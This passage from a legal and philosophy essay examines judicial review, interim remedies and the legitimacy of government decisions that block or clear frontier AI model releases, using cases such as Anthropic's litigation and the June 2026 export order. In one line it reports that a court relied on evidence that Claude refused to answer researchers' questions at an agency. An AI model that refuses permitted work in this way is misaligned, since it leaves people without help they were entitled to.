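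Neither exception gives a challenger a reason to keep litigating. Legion had its tool back, and a ruling would mainly have helped other companies. Anthropic had even more reason to avoid a lawsuit. When The Next Web asked about Legion's suit, Anthropic pointed to an earlier statement that it was "grateful to the administration". A developer that needs officials' goodwill for its next model will often prefer to negotiate.

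The government can therefore avoid an unfavourable precedent by withdrawing an order soon after someone sues. Nothing public suggests that Commerce did so here, since it had already relaxed the controls on Mythos 5 after talks with Anthropic. English courts have more freedom to decide a public law question after the dispute has ended. Under *ex parte Salem* (1999), they may do so if there is a good reason, for example if many similar cases are expected.

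### Remedies for a product with a short life

A judge can suspend a regulator's decision before the final ruling. A judge who finds the decision unlawful can annul it or send it back to the regulator, sometimes leaving it in force while the regulator reconsiders. How useful each remedy is depends on how long it takes to get. The table gives the time from filing to each ruling.

| Case | Ruling on interim suspension | Final ruling at that level |
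|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, California | 17 days: measures blocked | 171 days: unlawful |
| Anthropic, D.C. Circuit | 30 days: refused | 200 days: upheld |
| FedEx, both courts | None | Three years: upheld |
| Pfizer, EU | Five months: refused | Over three and a half years: upheld |

The D.C. Circuit expedited Anthropic's case. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse records that the judges heard argument on 19 May, ten weeks after the petition. They ruled 129 days later.

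Suppose a model stays competitive for nine months, or about 274 days. If a court annuls a refusal after 200 days, the developer has 74 days left. If the court instead sends the decision back and the regulator takes 90 days to decide again, the model will be out of date before the new decision. An interim ruling after 17 days would leave 257 days.

A company can lose the benefit of winning in court even when the case moves quickly. In October 2002, less than a year after it sued, Schneider Electric persuaded an EU court to annul the European Commission's ban on its merger with Legrand. The Commission reopened its investigation and raised objections again, and Schneider sold Legrand that December. Unlike American administrative law, EU law allows damages for a sufficiently serious breach.

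Interim suspension is therefore the remedy that matters most to a developer, but courts grant it sparingly. An American judge considers whether the challenger is likely to win, whether it will suffer irreparable harm, how the harms on each side compare, and the public interest. In Washington's federal courts, lost money usually counts as irreparable harm only if it threatens the company's survival. This is probably why Legion called its harm "existential" in its complaint.

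A company that wants an export decision suspended must show that it is likely to win under the FedEx test. Justia's *Changji Esquel Textile Co. Ltd. v. Gina Raimondo* (2022) reports that the Xinjiang mill failed to show this. Even a good case does not guarantee suspension. The Volokh Conspiracy's *D.C. Circuit Declines to Stay Department of War's "Supply-Chain Risk" Designation* (2026) lists Judge Henderson among the three judges who refused to suspend Anthropic's designation in April. She dissented in September because she thought the designation was unlawful.

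Judge Richard Posner proposed a formula for these rulings in *American Hospital Supply v. Hospital Products* (1986). If P is the chance that the challenger wins, a judge should suspend the decision when

P × (harm to the challenger from waiting) > (1 − P) × (harm to the other side from suspension).

In the invented case, releasing the model with the filter brings $11 million of benefit a year and an expected loss of $0.8 million. A judge who counts the users' benefit as well as the company's should suspend a refusal if the company's chance of winning is above about 7%. If the most skilled attackers can get round the filter, the expected loss rises to $10.8 million and the threshold rises to about 50%. The judge would have to choose between these figures within days, though the analysts couldn't settle which was right.

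The formula also assumes that the harm ends when the suspension ends. This is roughly true of a hosted model but not of published weights, so a judge should almost never let a company publish weights under an interim order.

### Faster review, automatic expiry and secrecy

The procurement law behind the D.C. Circuit case offers one model for faster review. A company has 60 days to petition the appeals court directly, skipping the trial court (Hickey 2026, *Anthropic Challenges the Pentagon's Supply Chain Risk Determination*). The judges in that case examined the government's evidence, which they could not easily have done under the FedEx test.

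A quicker route to court is of limited use if judges accept most of what the government tells them. Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War's Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026) reports that the court asked only whether the department's decision was reasonable and, because national security was involved, resolved ambiguities in the government's favor. The court relied partly on evidence that Claude had refused to answer researchers' questions at one agency.

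At present, delay hurts the company, which stays off the market while it litigates. Rasser proposes that restrictions expire automatically, which would put the time pressure on the government instead. A court could review officials' written finding afterwards. Anthropic's draft bill would go further by making officials persuade a judge before they could stop a model.

The 30-day limit in Rasser's plan would not have shortened the June order, which ended after 18 days. His 72-hour emergency review might have made more difference, because an independent reviewer would have had to check the jailbreak before Commerce imposed even a temporary order. Rasser answers the objection that nobody can evaluate a frontier model in three days by saying that reviewers would only have to check one specific claim against earlier tests of the same model. He cites more than 40 evaluations by the Commerce Department's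 testing centre as evidence that this works. Those evaluations show that the centre can test models, but not that it can do so in three days, and it has only about 30 staff.

Officials have good arguments for less review. A court filing could reveal how a jailbreak works before the developer has fixed it. A judge may need weeks to understand the test results, when an attacker may need only hours to cause harm. A mistaken suspension can also be reversed, unlike an attack on a hospital.

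These arguments justify letting an order take effect before a judge reviews it, and holding some hearings in private. They are much weaker as a defence of an open-ended order that no judge ever reviews, because by the second week officials have had time to write down what they know, and a judge can read their account in private.

American courts have reviewed secret orders to technology companies. In 2007 Yahoo refused to comply with surveillance orders, and the government took it to the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court, which normally hears only the government's side. Yahoo was allowed to argue its case but lost after about five months, and lost its appeal four months later. The public did not learn the company's name until 2013. Courts can therefore review such orders without revealing secrets, but secret review is not necessarily fast, and outsiders could not judge whether the court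 had been too deferential.

A specialist court for AI would need its own deadline and technical help independent of both sides. Britain's Competition Appeal Tribunal, which reviews merger decisions, has economists among its members. An AI court could have security-cleared engineers to rerun the disputed test, and a 14-day limit for deciding whether an emergency order should continue.

A ban on publishing weights should be the one exception to automatic expiry, staying in force until a judge has ruled. The statute should give the judge a deadline so that officials cannot make a temporary ban permanent by doing nothing.

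## Whether meeting the legal standards justifies the decision

Suppose a commission refuses to license the model in the invented case, under a statute that lets it refuse any frontier model that poses an "unreasonable risk", and meets every legal standard in doing so. It published its limit in advance, heard the developer, gave full reasons and explained why no filter would be enough. A judge upholds the refusal. The developer can still ask what gives five commissioners the right to decide how much risk the country takes, and a hospital could have asked the same question if they had cleared the model.

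Administrative law suggests this answer:

1. Anyone who imposes a serious risk on other people, or permits someone else to impose it, needs a right to decide for them.
2. A public body gets that right by acting lawfully, fairly and reasonably.
3. The commission acted lawfully, fairly and reasonably.
4. Its decision is therefore justified.

The first premise is hard to reject. It covers refusals as well as releases, because a refusal leaves hospitals exposed to flaws that the model would have helped them find. But the premises don't fully support the conclusion, because a right to decide includes some right to decide wrongly. When a jury acquits a guilty man after a fair trial, the acquittal is binding even though it is mistaken. At most, the premises show that the commission was entitled to decide and that others should put up with the result. They cannot show that a 1 in 200 chance of an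 attack really is too high.

Even the regulator's entitlement to decide depends on what the second premise means. It could mean that meeting the legal standards is sufficient for a right to decide, that it is necessary, or only that it contributes to such a right.

### Sufficient, necessary or a contribution

In *Minister of the Interior v Lockhat* (1961), South Africa's highest court upheld the division of Durban into racial zones. It reasoned that Parliament must have expected the Group Areas Act to cause substantial inequality, so officials who caused it acted within their powers. Durban's Indian residents had a great deal to lose from the zoning but could not vote for that Parliament. If legality and a court's approval were enough to make a decision legitimate, this zoning would have been legitimate.

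Requiring the legislature to answer to the people it governs would exclude apartheid, but a democratic legislature can still give officials a power without deciding anything about how they should use it.

Emergencies challenge the claim that a decision must meet the legal standards to be justified. An official might learn that a developer is about to publish the weights of a model that gives reliable instructions for making a pandemic virus. If the official ordered the company to wait, most people would approve, even if no statute allowed anyone to stop the release. The case resembles that of a hiker who breaks into a cabin to survive a blizzard. The hiker has an excellent reason but no right to the cabin, and owes the owner an explanation and payment for the damage. The official would likewise be doing the right thing without authority, and should promptly ask the legislature for it. So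 legality may still be necessary for a right to decide, even though an act can be justified without that right.

Not every legal rule can be necessary to justify a decision, however. A commission does not lose its moral right to decide because it sent a letter a day late. Nor does that right depend on whether the commission is in the EU, where proportionality is a general requirement, or in the United States, where it is not. *An Administrative Jurisprudence* identifies five principles underlying the local rules: authorisation, notice, justification, coherence and procedural fairness. By these principles, some settled law requires too little. For example, American agencies need not justify how they choose to make policy, so an AI commission could decide case by case for years without explaining why it had never issued a general rule.

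Access to a court may also be necessary to justify a decision. Caputo quotes the legal scholar Louis Jaffe, who wrote in 1965 that judicial review was a necessary condition of legitimate administrative power, "psychologically if not logically". By Jaffe's standard, the power used to issue the June 2026 export-control order is harder to defend as legitimate, because Congress exempted that power from ordinary review.

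The legal standards most plausibly contribute to a regulator's right to decide without guaranteeing it. A hearing corrects errors and treats the developer with respect, and reasons let outsiders check the decision. This explains why a secret order with a doubtful legal basis is much worse than an otherwise sound order with a procedural slip. But nobody can say how many of these contributions are enough to establish the right, and an official could claim that great expertise makes up for great secrecy. A sensible rule would require a power granted by an accountable legislature, except in emergencies, and treat the other standards as strengthening or weakening the regulator's claim. This rule would still leave open who chose the acceptable level of risk.

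### When the legislature made no choice

In *The Reformation of American Administrative Law* (1975), Richard Stewart described a traditional theory that treats American agencies as a "transmission belt" for the legislature's decisions. The legislature makes the choice, the agency applies it to particular cases, and courts check that the agency has added nothing of its own. On this view, an official's power over a company is no more troubling than a clerk's, because voters' representatives have already decided what should happen.

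The theory works well for a mandate that forbids any model with more than a 1 in 1,000 yearly chance of a $1 billion attack. It fails for a mandate that forbids "unreasonable risk", because Congress hasn't decided how much risk to allow, so the commission has no such decision to carry out. Stewart saw the same failure in the statutes of his own time and described how judges had responded by letting more groups take part in agency decisions, which turned the agency into a substitute for the political process. He doubted this would work, because someone had to decide which groups could take part, and the agency still had no agreed way to weigh what they wanted.

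The President also connects regulators to voters, particularly now that he can dismiss the heads of agencies. But a single vote for president covers hundreds of questions, and hardly anyone casts it with a 1 in 200 chance of a cyberattack in mind. *Reasoned Administration* (Mashaw, 2007) calls the electoral connection "notoriously thin". *Beyond Accountability* (Bressman, 2003) argues that majority control does not reliably prevent arbitrary decisions. For example, a president could punish an unpopular AI company, and most voters might approve.

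### Reasons that a loser could accept

Mashaw instead grounds an agency's authority in the reasons it gives. Courts usually value reasons because they help a judge review a decision or help a company decide whether to sue. Mashaw thinks reasons matter beyond these uses, because an official who coerces people without explanation treats them as objects to be managed, when they are capable of judging reasons for themselves. People who disagree with a decision can still accept it as legitimate if they can see it as a plausible way of pursuing common purposes.

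This would change what a regulator owes to people at risk. American law gives them few rights to a hearing, court review or reasons, and the right to reasons usually depends on the other two. Mashaw would make it independent, so a commission that cleared a model would owe hospitals an explanation even if no hospital could sue. He answers the complaint that this would be too much work by quoting Justice Thurgood Marshall's reply that "it is not burdensome to give reasons when reasons exist".

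The proposal is attractive, but it does not fill the gap that Stewart found. In the invented case, a refusal and a release are both plausible ways to pursue common purposes, so either would be legitimate on Mashaw's account. A hospital that reads the reasons for a release may agree that they are rational and still want to know why the commissioners' attitude to risk should prevail over its own. Mashaw concludes only that administration needs reasons to defend its democratic legitimacy, not that reasons are sufficient.

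### A morality in the form of law

Lon Fuller's *The Morality of Law* (1964) tells of a king called Rex who fails to make law in eight ways. For example, he decides disputes case by case instead of making rules, keeps the rules secret, changes them constantly, applies them to past conduct, or ignores them when judging cases. Fuller concluded that law has an internal morality. Officials who publish clear rules and stick to them show a kind of respect for the people who have to plan their lives around those rules.

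Sunstein and Vermeule (2017), in *The Morality of Administrative Law*, find the same morality in American doctrine. Courts make agencies follow their own regulations and are wary of retroactive rules, for example, and they see such doctrines as parts of one whole. But they caution that many of the doctrines have an unclear legal source and may not always make people better off, and that perhaps judges should not be the ones to enforce them. A critical Cato Institute review of their later book, *Law and Leviathan*, notes that these "surrogate safeguards" are meant to legitimate agencies' power rather than curtail it.

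Fuller's principles help somewhat against a vague mandate. A commission that decides each application on instinct repeats Rex's first mistake, which it could avoid by publishing a limit of 1 in 500 and applying it to everyone. But a limit of 1 in 50 or 1 in 50,000 would satisfy the principles equally well. According to the Federalist Society's *Is Our Modern Administrative State Unmoored from the Morality of Law*, Fuller wanted a framework that did not depend on the substance of the rules. The philosopher H. L. A. Hart objected in 1965 that a poisoner also follows principles, such as avoiding poisons that make the victim vomit, and that nobody would call them a morality. The comparison is too harsh, because published rules give citizens some benefit and the poisoner's principles give the victim none, but Hart was right that doing something in an orderly way does not make it worth doing.

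Law & Liberty's *Leviathan's Apologists* objects that Fuller was discussing legislation and so left out safeguards for individual cases, such as a neutral judge and a full chance to present a defence. A decision on one company's model needs these safeguards too, which is a reason to add procedural fairness to Fuller's list.

Kevin Frazier, writing for the Cato Institute, judged the June order by principles much like Fuller's. He complained that the public learned of it from Anthropic rather than the government, that developers had no warning, that the legal basis was doubtful, and that other companies with similar models had received no such letter. The complaint about warning is the weakest, because the order restricted future access and punished nobody for past conduct, and Frazier concedes that some scholars had foreseen this use of export law. His argument that like cases should be treated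 alike is better, because it would hold even if the order had been lawful.

Frazier also quotes Anthropic's view that the government should be able to block unsafe releases through a "statutory process that is transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts". Anthropic had just lost its newest product, so it had an interest in any process slower and more predictable than a letter sent on a Friday evening. Such a statute would probably give developers notice, evidence and judicial review. A licence could also reassure customers and help a developer's legal defence if the model later did harm, while the cost of applying would burden smaller rivals more. These advantages don't make Anthropic wrong, but they are a reason to check what the same statute would give people who would suffer from a bad release.

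### Whether obedience works better

In *The Morality of Freedom* (1986), Joseph Raz argued that an authority is normally legitimate over someone if following its instructions would help that person act on the reasons that already apply to them better than relying on their own judgement would. A developer already has strong reasons not to help criminals attack hospitals. If it would avoid doing so more reliably by obeying the commission than by relying on its own judgement, the commission has legitimate authority over it, even if the commission sometimes makes mistakes.

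A developer will reply that it knows its own model better than any official does, and Raz thought that an expert pharmacologist might not be bound by the government's authority on drug safety. But a developer also has a large financial stake in the release, and it may suspect that a rival will go ahead if it waits. A commission can address that worry by making every developer wait, which even a careful developer cannot do alone.

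Under Raz's theory, a licensing commission might have authority over a careless start-up but not over a laboratory whose testers are better than the commission's. A licensing law could hardly make that exception, because it would be open to abuse and every developer would claim to qualify.

Part of Raz's test can be checked against evidence. Officials and developers could each forecast misuse for the next 40 released models, and after five years anyone could compare the forecasts with what happened. The comparison would show who predicts attacks better, but not whether a 1 in 200 chance of an attack was worth taking. There would also be no results for models that the commission refused.

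The theory also explains why people should obey a regulator better than it explains why a regulator may expose them to risk. When the commission clears a model, it does not instruct the hospital to do anything. The hospital objects to being exposed to the model's risks, so asking whether it would do better by following instructions does not address its complaint.

### An equal say

*Minimally Democratic Administrative Law* (Mathews 2019) observes that every effort to reconcile powerful agencies with government by the people rests on a theory of democracy, even if nobody states it. Thomas Christiano argued in *The Constitution of Equality* (2008) that the point of democracy is equality. People disagree about justice and about one another's interests, he argued, and everyone's judgement is biased towards the life they know. In his view, giving each person an equal say treats them all as equals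 in a way they can all see, and someone who ignores a democratic decision because they think it mistaken puts their own judgement above everyone else's.

Christiano accepts that voters cannot settle technical details, so he would have citizens choose society's aims and leave officials and experts to find the means. A mandate that sets a numerical limit on risk fits that division fairly well. But under a mandate to prevent "unreasonable risk", the commissioners also choose the aim, and if they split three to two, one commissioner's tolerance for risk determines the outcome for 340 million people.

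Henry Richardson doubted that aims and means could be neatly separated. In *Democratic Autonomy* (2002), he argued that officials discover what an aim involves only as they pursue it. A legislature might want to protect hospitals and promote security research, and learn only later that the best filter against attackers also blocks the hospitals' own security staff. Somebody then has to reconsider the aims. Richardson feared that officials who did this alone would dominate the public, so he wanted them to reason about aims openly and with citizens, for example when they make rules.

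Abiri (2026), in *Regulating for AI Legitimacy*, also cares about who wrote the rules, but he uses "legitimacy" to mean that the public recognises power as rightful, which is closer to public acceptance than to a moral right. He would place important rules about AI in institutions that people already regard as authoritative, explain them in terms people can follow, and guarantee a second look at decisions. He illustrates the limits of procedure with Meta's Oversight Board, which reviews the company's decisions about users' posts and publishes reasoned opinions, much as a court would. The opinions may show that Meta applied its rules carefully, but they cannot justify Meta having so much power over public speech.

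A commission is in a better position than Meta because a legislature created it. But it is uncomfortably similar to Meta on the amount of risk, because although it can explain how it applied its limit of 1 in 500, it chose that limit itself.

### Procedure that stops agencies from acting

Under all these theories, the regulator must do more. Bagley argues in *The Procedure Fetish* that American lawyers already ask too much of regulators. He accepts that procedure can help preserve legitimacy and prevent interest groups from capturing agencies, but argues that its benefits are less direct than lawyers assume and that it may worsen the problems it is meant to solve. In a Notice & Comment post on *The Procedure Fetish*, he points out that Republican politicians have promoted extra procedural rules knowing they would hamstring agencies. He mainly criticizes people on the left who support regulation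 and defend the same kind of rules.

Caputo describes how the Environmental Protection Agency spent three years changing a single number, the limit on fine particles in the air. The agency processed 700,000 comments and wrote a 200-page introduction to the rule, which by statute needs only a "concise general statement". Caputo calls the underlying problem the capability-accountability trap. Governments need experts to deal with new technology, but the more expert an agency becomes, the less courts, legislators and voters understand its work. They respond by demanding records and reasons, which accumulate until the agency is both slow and hard to understand.

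Caputo hopes that AI tools will let outsiders search a huge record cheaply and find the assumptions that matter. Such tools could help a judge notice that a commission's estimate depends on a guess about how often criminals attack. They would be less useful for deciding whether to accept the risk. A commission that used one developer's model to explain its decision about another developer's model would also face questions about bias.

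*Legitimacy and Accountability in the Information-Era Administrative State*, a Georgetown University concept paper (Cohen, Edwards and colleagues, 2026), also rejects a model of legitimacy built around courts. It treats effective results as a minimum condition of legitimacy, along with transparency, fair treatment, equal access to policymakers and fidelity to the agency's mandate. An agency therefore loses legitimacy if it lets a known harm continue, or if its proceedings last for years and achieve nothing. The paper warns that extra procedure often helps those who can afford to use it, since a large company can hire the lawyers and experts that each new stage requires.

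These criticisms don't yet apply to how the United States regulates frontier models. The June order involved almost no procedure, and the White House let a few companies comment on a framework that the public has never seen. That fails Georgetown's conditions on transparency and equal access, and publishing a deadline would hardly have kept regulators from acting. Bagley's warning matters more for any future statute. If every developer could demand a trial-like hearing, a full analysis of alternatives and two appeals, the commission might clear dangerous models simply because refusing them would take too much work.

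### Two commissions, opposite answers

The comparison of the four mandates showed that one commission could approve the model in the invented case, another could refuse it, and the courts could uphold both decisions. Proportionality does not prevent this, because each commission can choose its own aim.

If both decisions pass every test, passing cannot justify choosing one over the other. The tests rule out bad options, such as refusing to release the model in order to help a minister's friend. Caputo notes that when courts do examine the substance of an agency's decision, they often ask whether it was plausible rather than correct. *The Resource Allocation Role of Reviewing Courts*, an older work on environmental agencies, observes that courts almost never overturn an agency's way of balancing competing considerations. Judges have good reasons for this restraint, but it makes their approval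 weak evidence that the agency struck the right balance.

A defender of the commissions might answer that fair procedures often justify opposite results. Either candidate can legitimately win the same election, and in John Rawls's example of gambling, any distribution of money that results from a series of fair bets is fair. But in both cases the procedure itself determines the result, whereas judicial review leaves a range of permissible decisions. The commissioners choose within that range according to their own view of risk, so the defender needs to justify their right to make that choice.

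The commission could justify much of the decision by appealing to its expertise, because its analysts know more than legislators about how models fail and how attackers behave. But that expertise does not settle whether hospitals should have to bear the risk. Hospital staff also know better than software testers how long they can treat patients without computers, and Cohen and colleagues warn that relying only on technical experts crowds out what affected people know. Britain's NICE, which advises on which treatments the health service should fund, recognised in 2002 that scientific knowledge did not qualify its advisers to settle questions of social values. It set up a Citizens Council of 30 members of the public to advise on them.

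Public deliberation by the agency, as Richardson proposed, is therefore a better reply. Public comment on the risk limit would at least give people a chance to influence the choice. Caputo (2025), in *(When) Should We Delegate AI Governance to AIs?*, argues that participation improves the quality and legitimacy of agencies' work. But it doesn't give everyone an equal say, because organised interests tend to dominate it. A randomly chosen panel would be more representative, but it would be unelected, like the agency. Ireland dealt with this problem when it reconsidered its ban on abortion. An assembly of 99 randomly chosen citizens and a chair made recommendations, and voters then decided in a 2018 referendum.

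The third and weakest reply is that the legislature can always correct the commission, so its silence implies consent. Congress is silent about most things because passing a law is hard, and a president who agreed with the commission could veto the correction. The Congressional Review Act of 1996 offers a quicker way to cancel agencies' rules, but Congress used it only once before 2017, and it does not cover a decision about one company. Correction would also come too late if the model's weights were already public.

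The reply is stronger if the legislature has to act to keep the policy in force. Congress could require the commission to propose a risk limit after public hearings, and then vote on that limit every two years. If Congress failed to vote, a strict fallback limit in the original statute would apply. Bagley counts the REINS Act, a bill that would make major rules depend on a vote in Congress, among the measures designed to hamstring agencies. Voting on a single limit would be a much lighter burden than voting on every major rule, and the fallback would keep the commission from being powerless if Congress deadlocked. The vote would also give the commission a legislative choice to carry out, as Stewart's theory requires.

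Until a legislature does something like this, the commission can still argue that if it does not decide, the developer will. The developer has no public mandate, profits from the release, and does not have to hear from the hospitals. This argument gives the developer a good reason to obey a refusal even under a vague statute, provided that the commission acted lawfully and fairly. The argument is much weaker as a defense of a clearance, because the developer then gets what it wanted and the hospitals are asked to accept a risk that no elected representative has approved.

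### People abroad

None of these repairs gives a say to people outside the country. A model that an American commission clears can help criminals attack a hospital in Nairobi or Warsaw, and the patients there cannot vote for Congress. They would have little chance in an American court either, because they would have to show an injury, as an American hospital would, and the Supreme Court held in *Agency for International Development v. Alliance for Open Society* (2020) that foreign citizens outside American territory have no rights under the US Constitution.

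Leaving foreigners out of a cost-benefit test can change the result. Suppose the 1 in 200 chance in the invented case covers only attacks on American targets, and the model also creates a 1 in 100 chance each year of a $1 billion attack somewhere else. The expected loss is $5 million a year at home and $10 million abroad. If American benefits are $12 million a year, the release passes the test when the commission ignores foreigners and fails when it counts their losses. If foreign users also gain $4 million a year, total benefits rise to $16 million and the release passes again, so a global calculation has to include foreigners' gains as well as their losses.

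In 2017 the Trump administration made this kind of choice when it stopped counting damage abroad in its estimates of the harm done by carbon emissions. Congress's auditors found that the new estimates were about seven times lower than the earlier ones. A regulator could reach a carefully reasoned decision using either method.

Foreigners' own governments can give them only limited protection, which weakens one defence of ignoring them. The European Commission can order a model off the EU market, but it cannot stop a gang outside the EU from using the model against a Polish hospital, and many countries have no regulator able to test a frontier model. Another defence draws on Christiano's theory, which bases an equal say on people having roughly equal stakes in a shared world. Most foreigners have little at stake in an American decision about school buses or pensions, but they can have more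 at stake in the release of a model that anyone can use over the internet. Their stakes still vary, though, and a worldwide vote would not suit licensing decisions.

International law takes a more modest approach. In the *Trail Smelter* arbitration, which ended in 1941, a tribunal considered fumes from a Canadian smelter that had damaged farms in Washington State. It held that no country may let its territory be used to cause serious injury by fumes in another, where clear evidence proves the injury. The Espoo Convention of 1991, on environmental effects that cross borders, applies before any damage occurs. A government planning a project such as a nuclear power station must notify the countries the project may seriously affect, and must let their public comment on the same terms as its own. An AI commission could similarly share its test results with foreign regulators before a release and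 answer their objections when it gives reasons for its decision.

A restriction can also hurt foreigners. The June order cut off a Canadian nurse and a Polish hospital along with any spies, with no notice to them or their governments. People abroad may therefore bear the risk when American officials clear a model and lose its benefits when they block it. The argument that these officials have the right to decide rests on a mandate from American voters, so it gives people abroad very little reason to accept either result.
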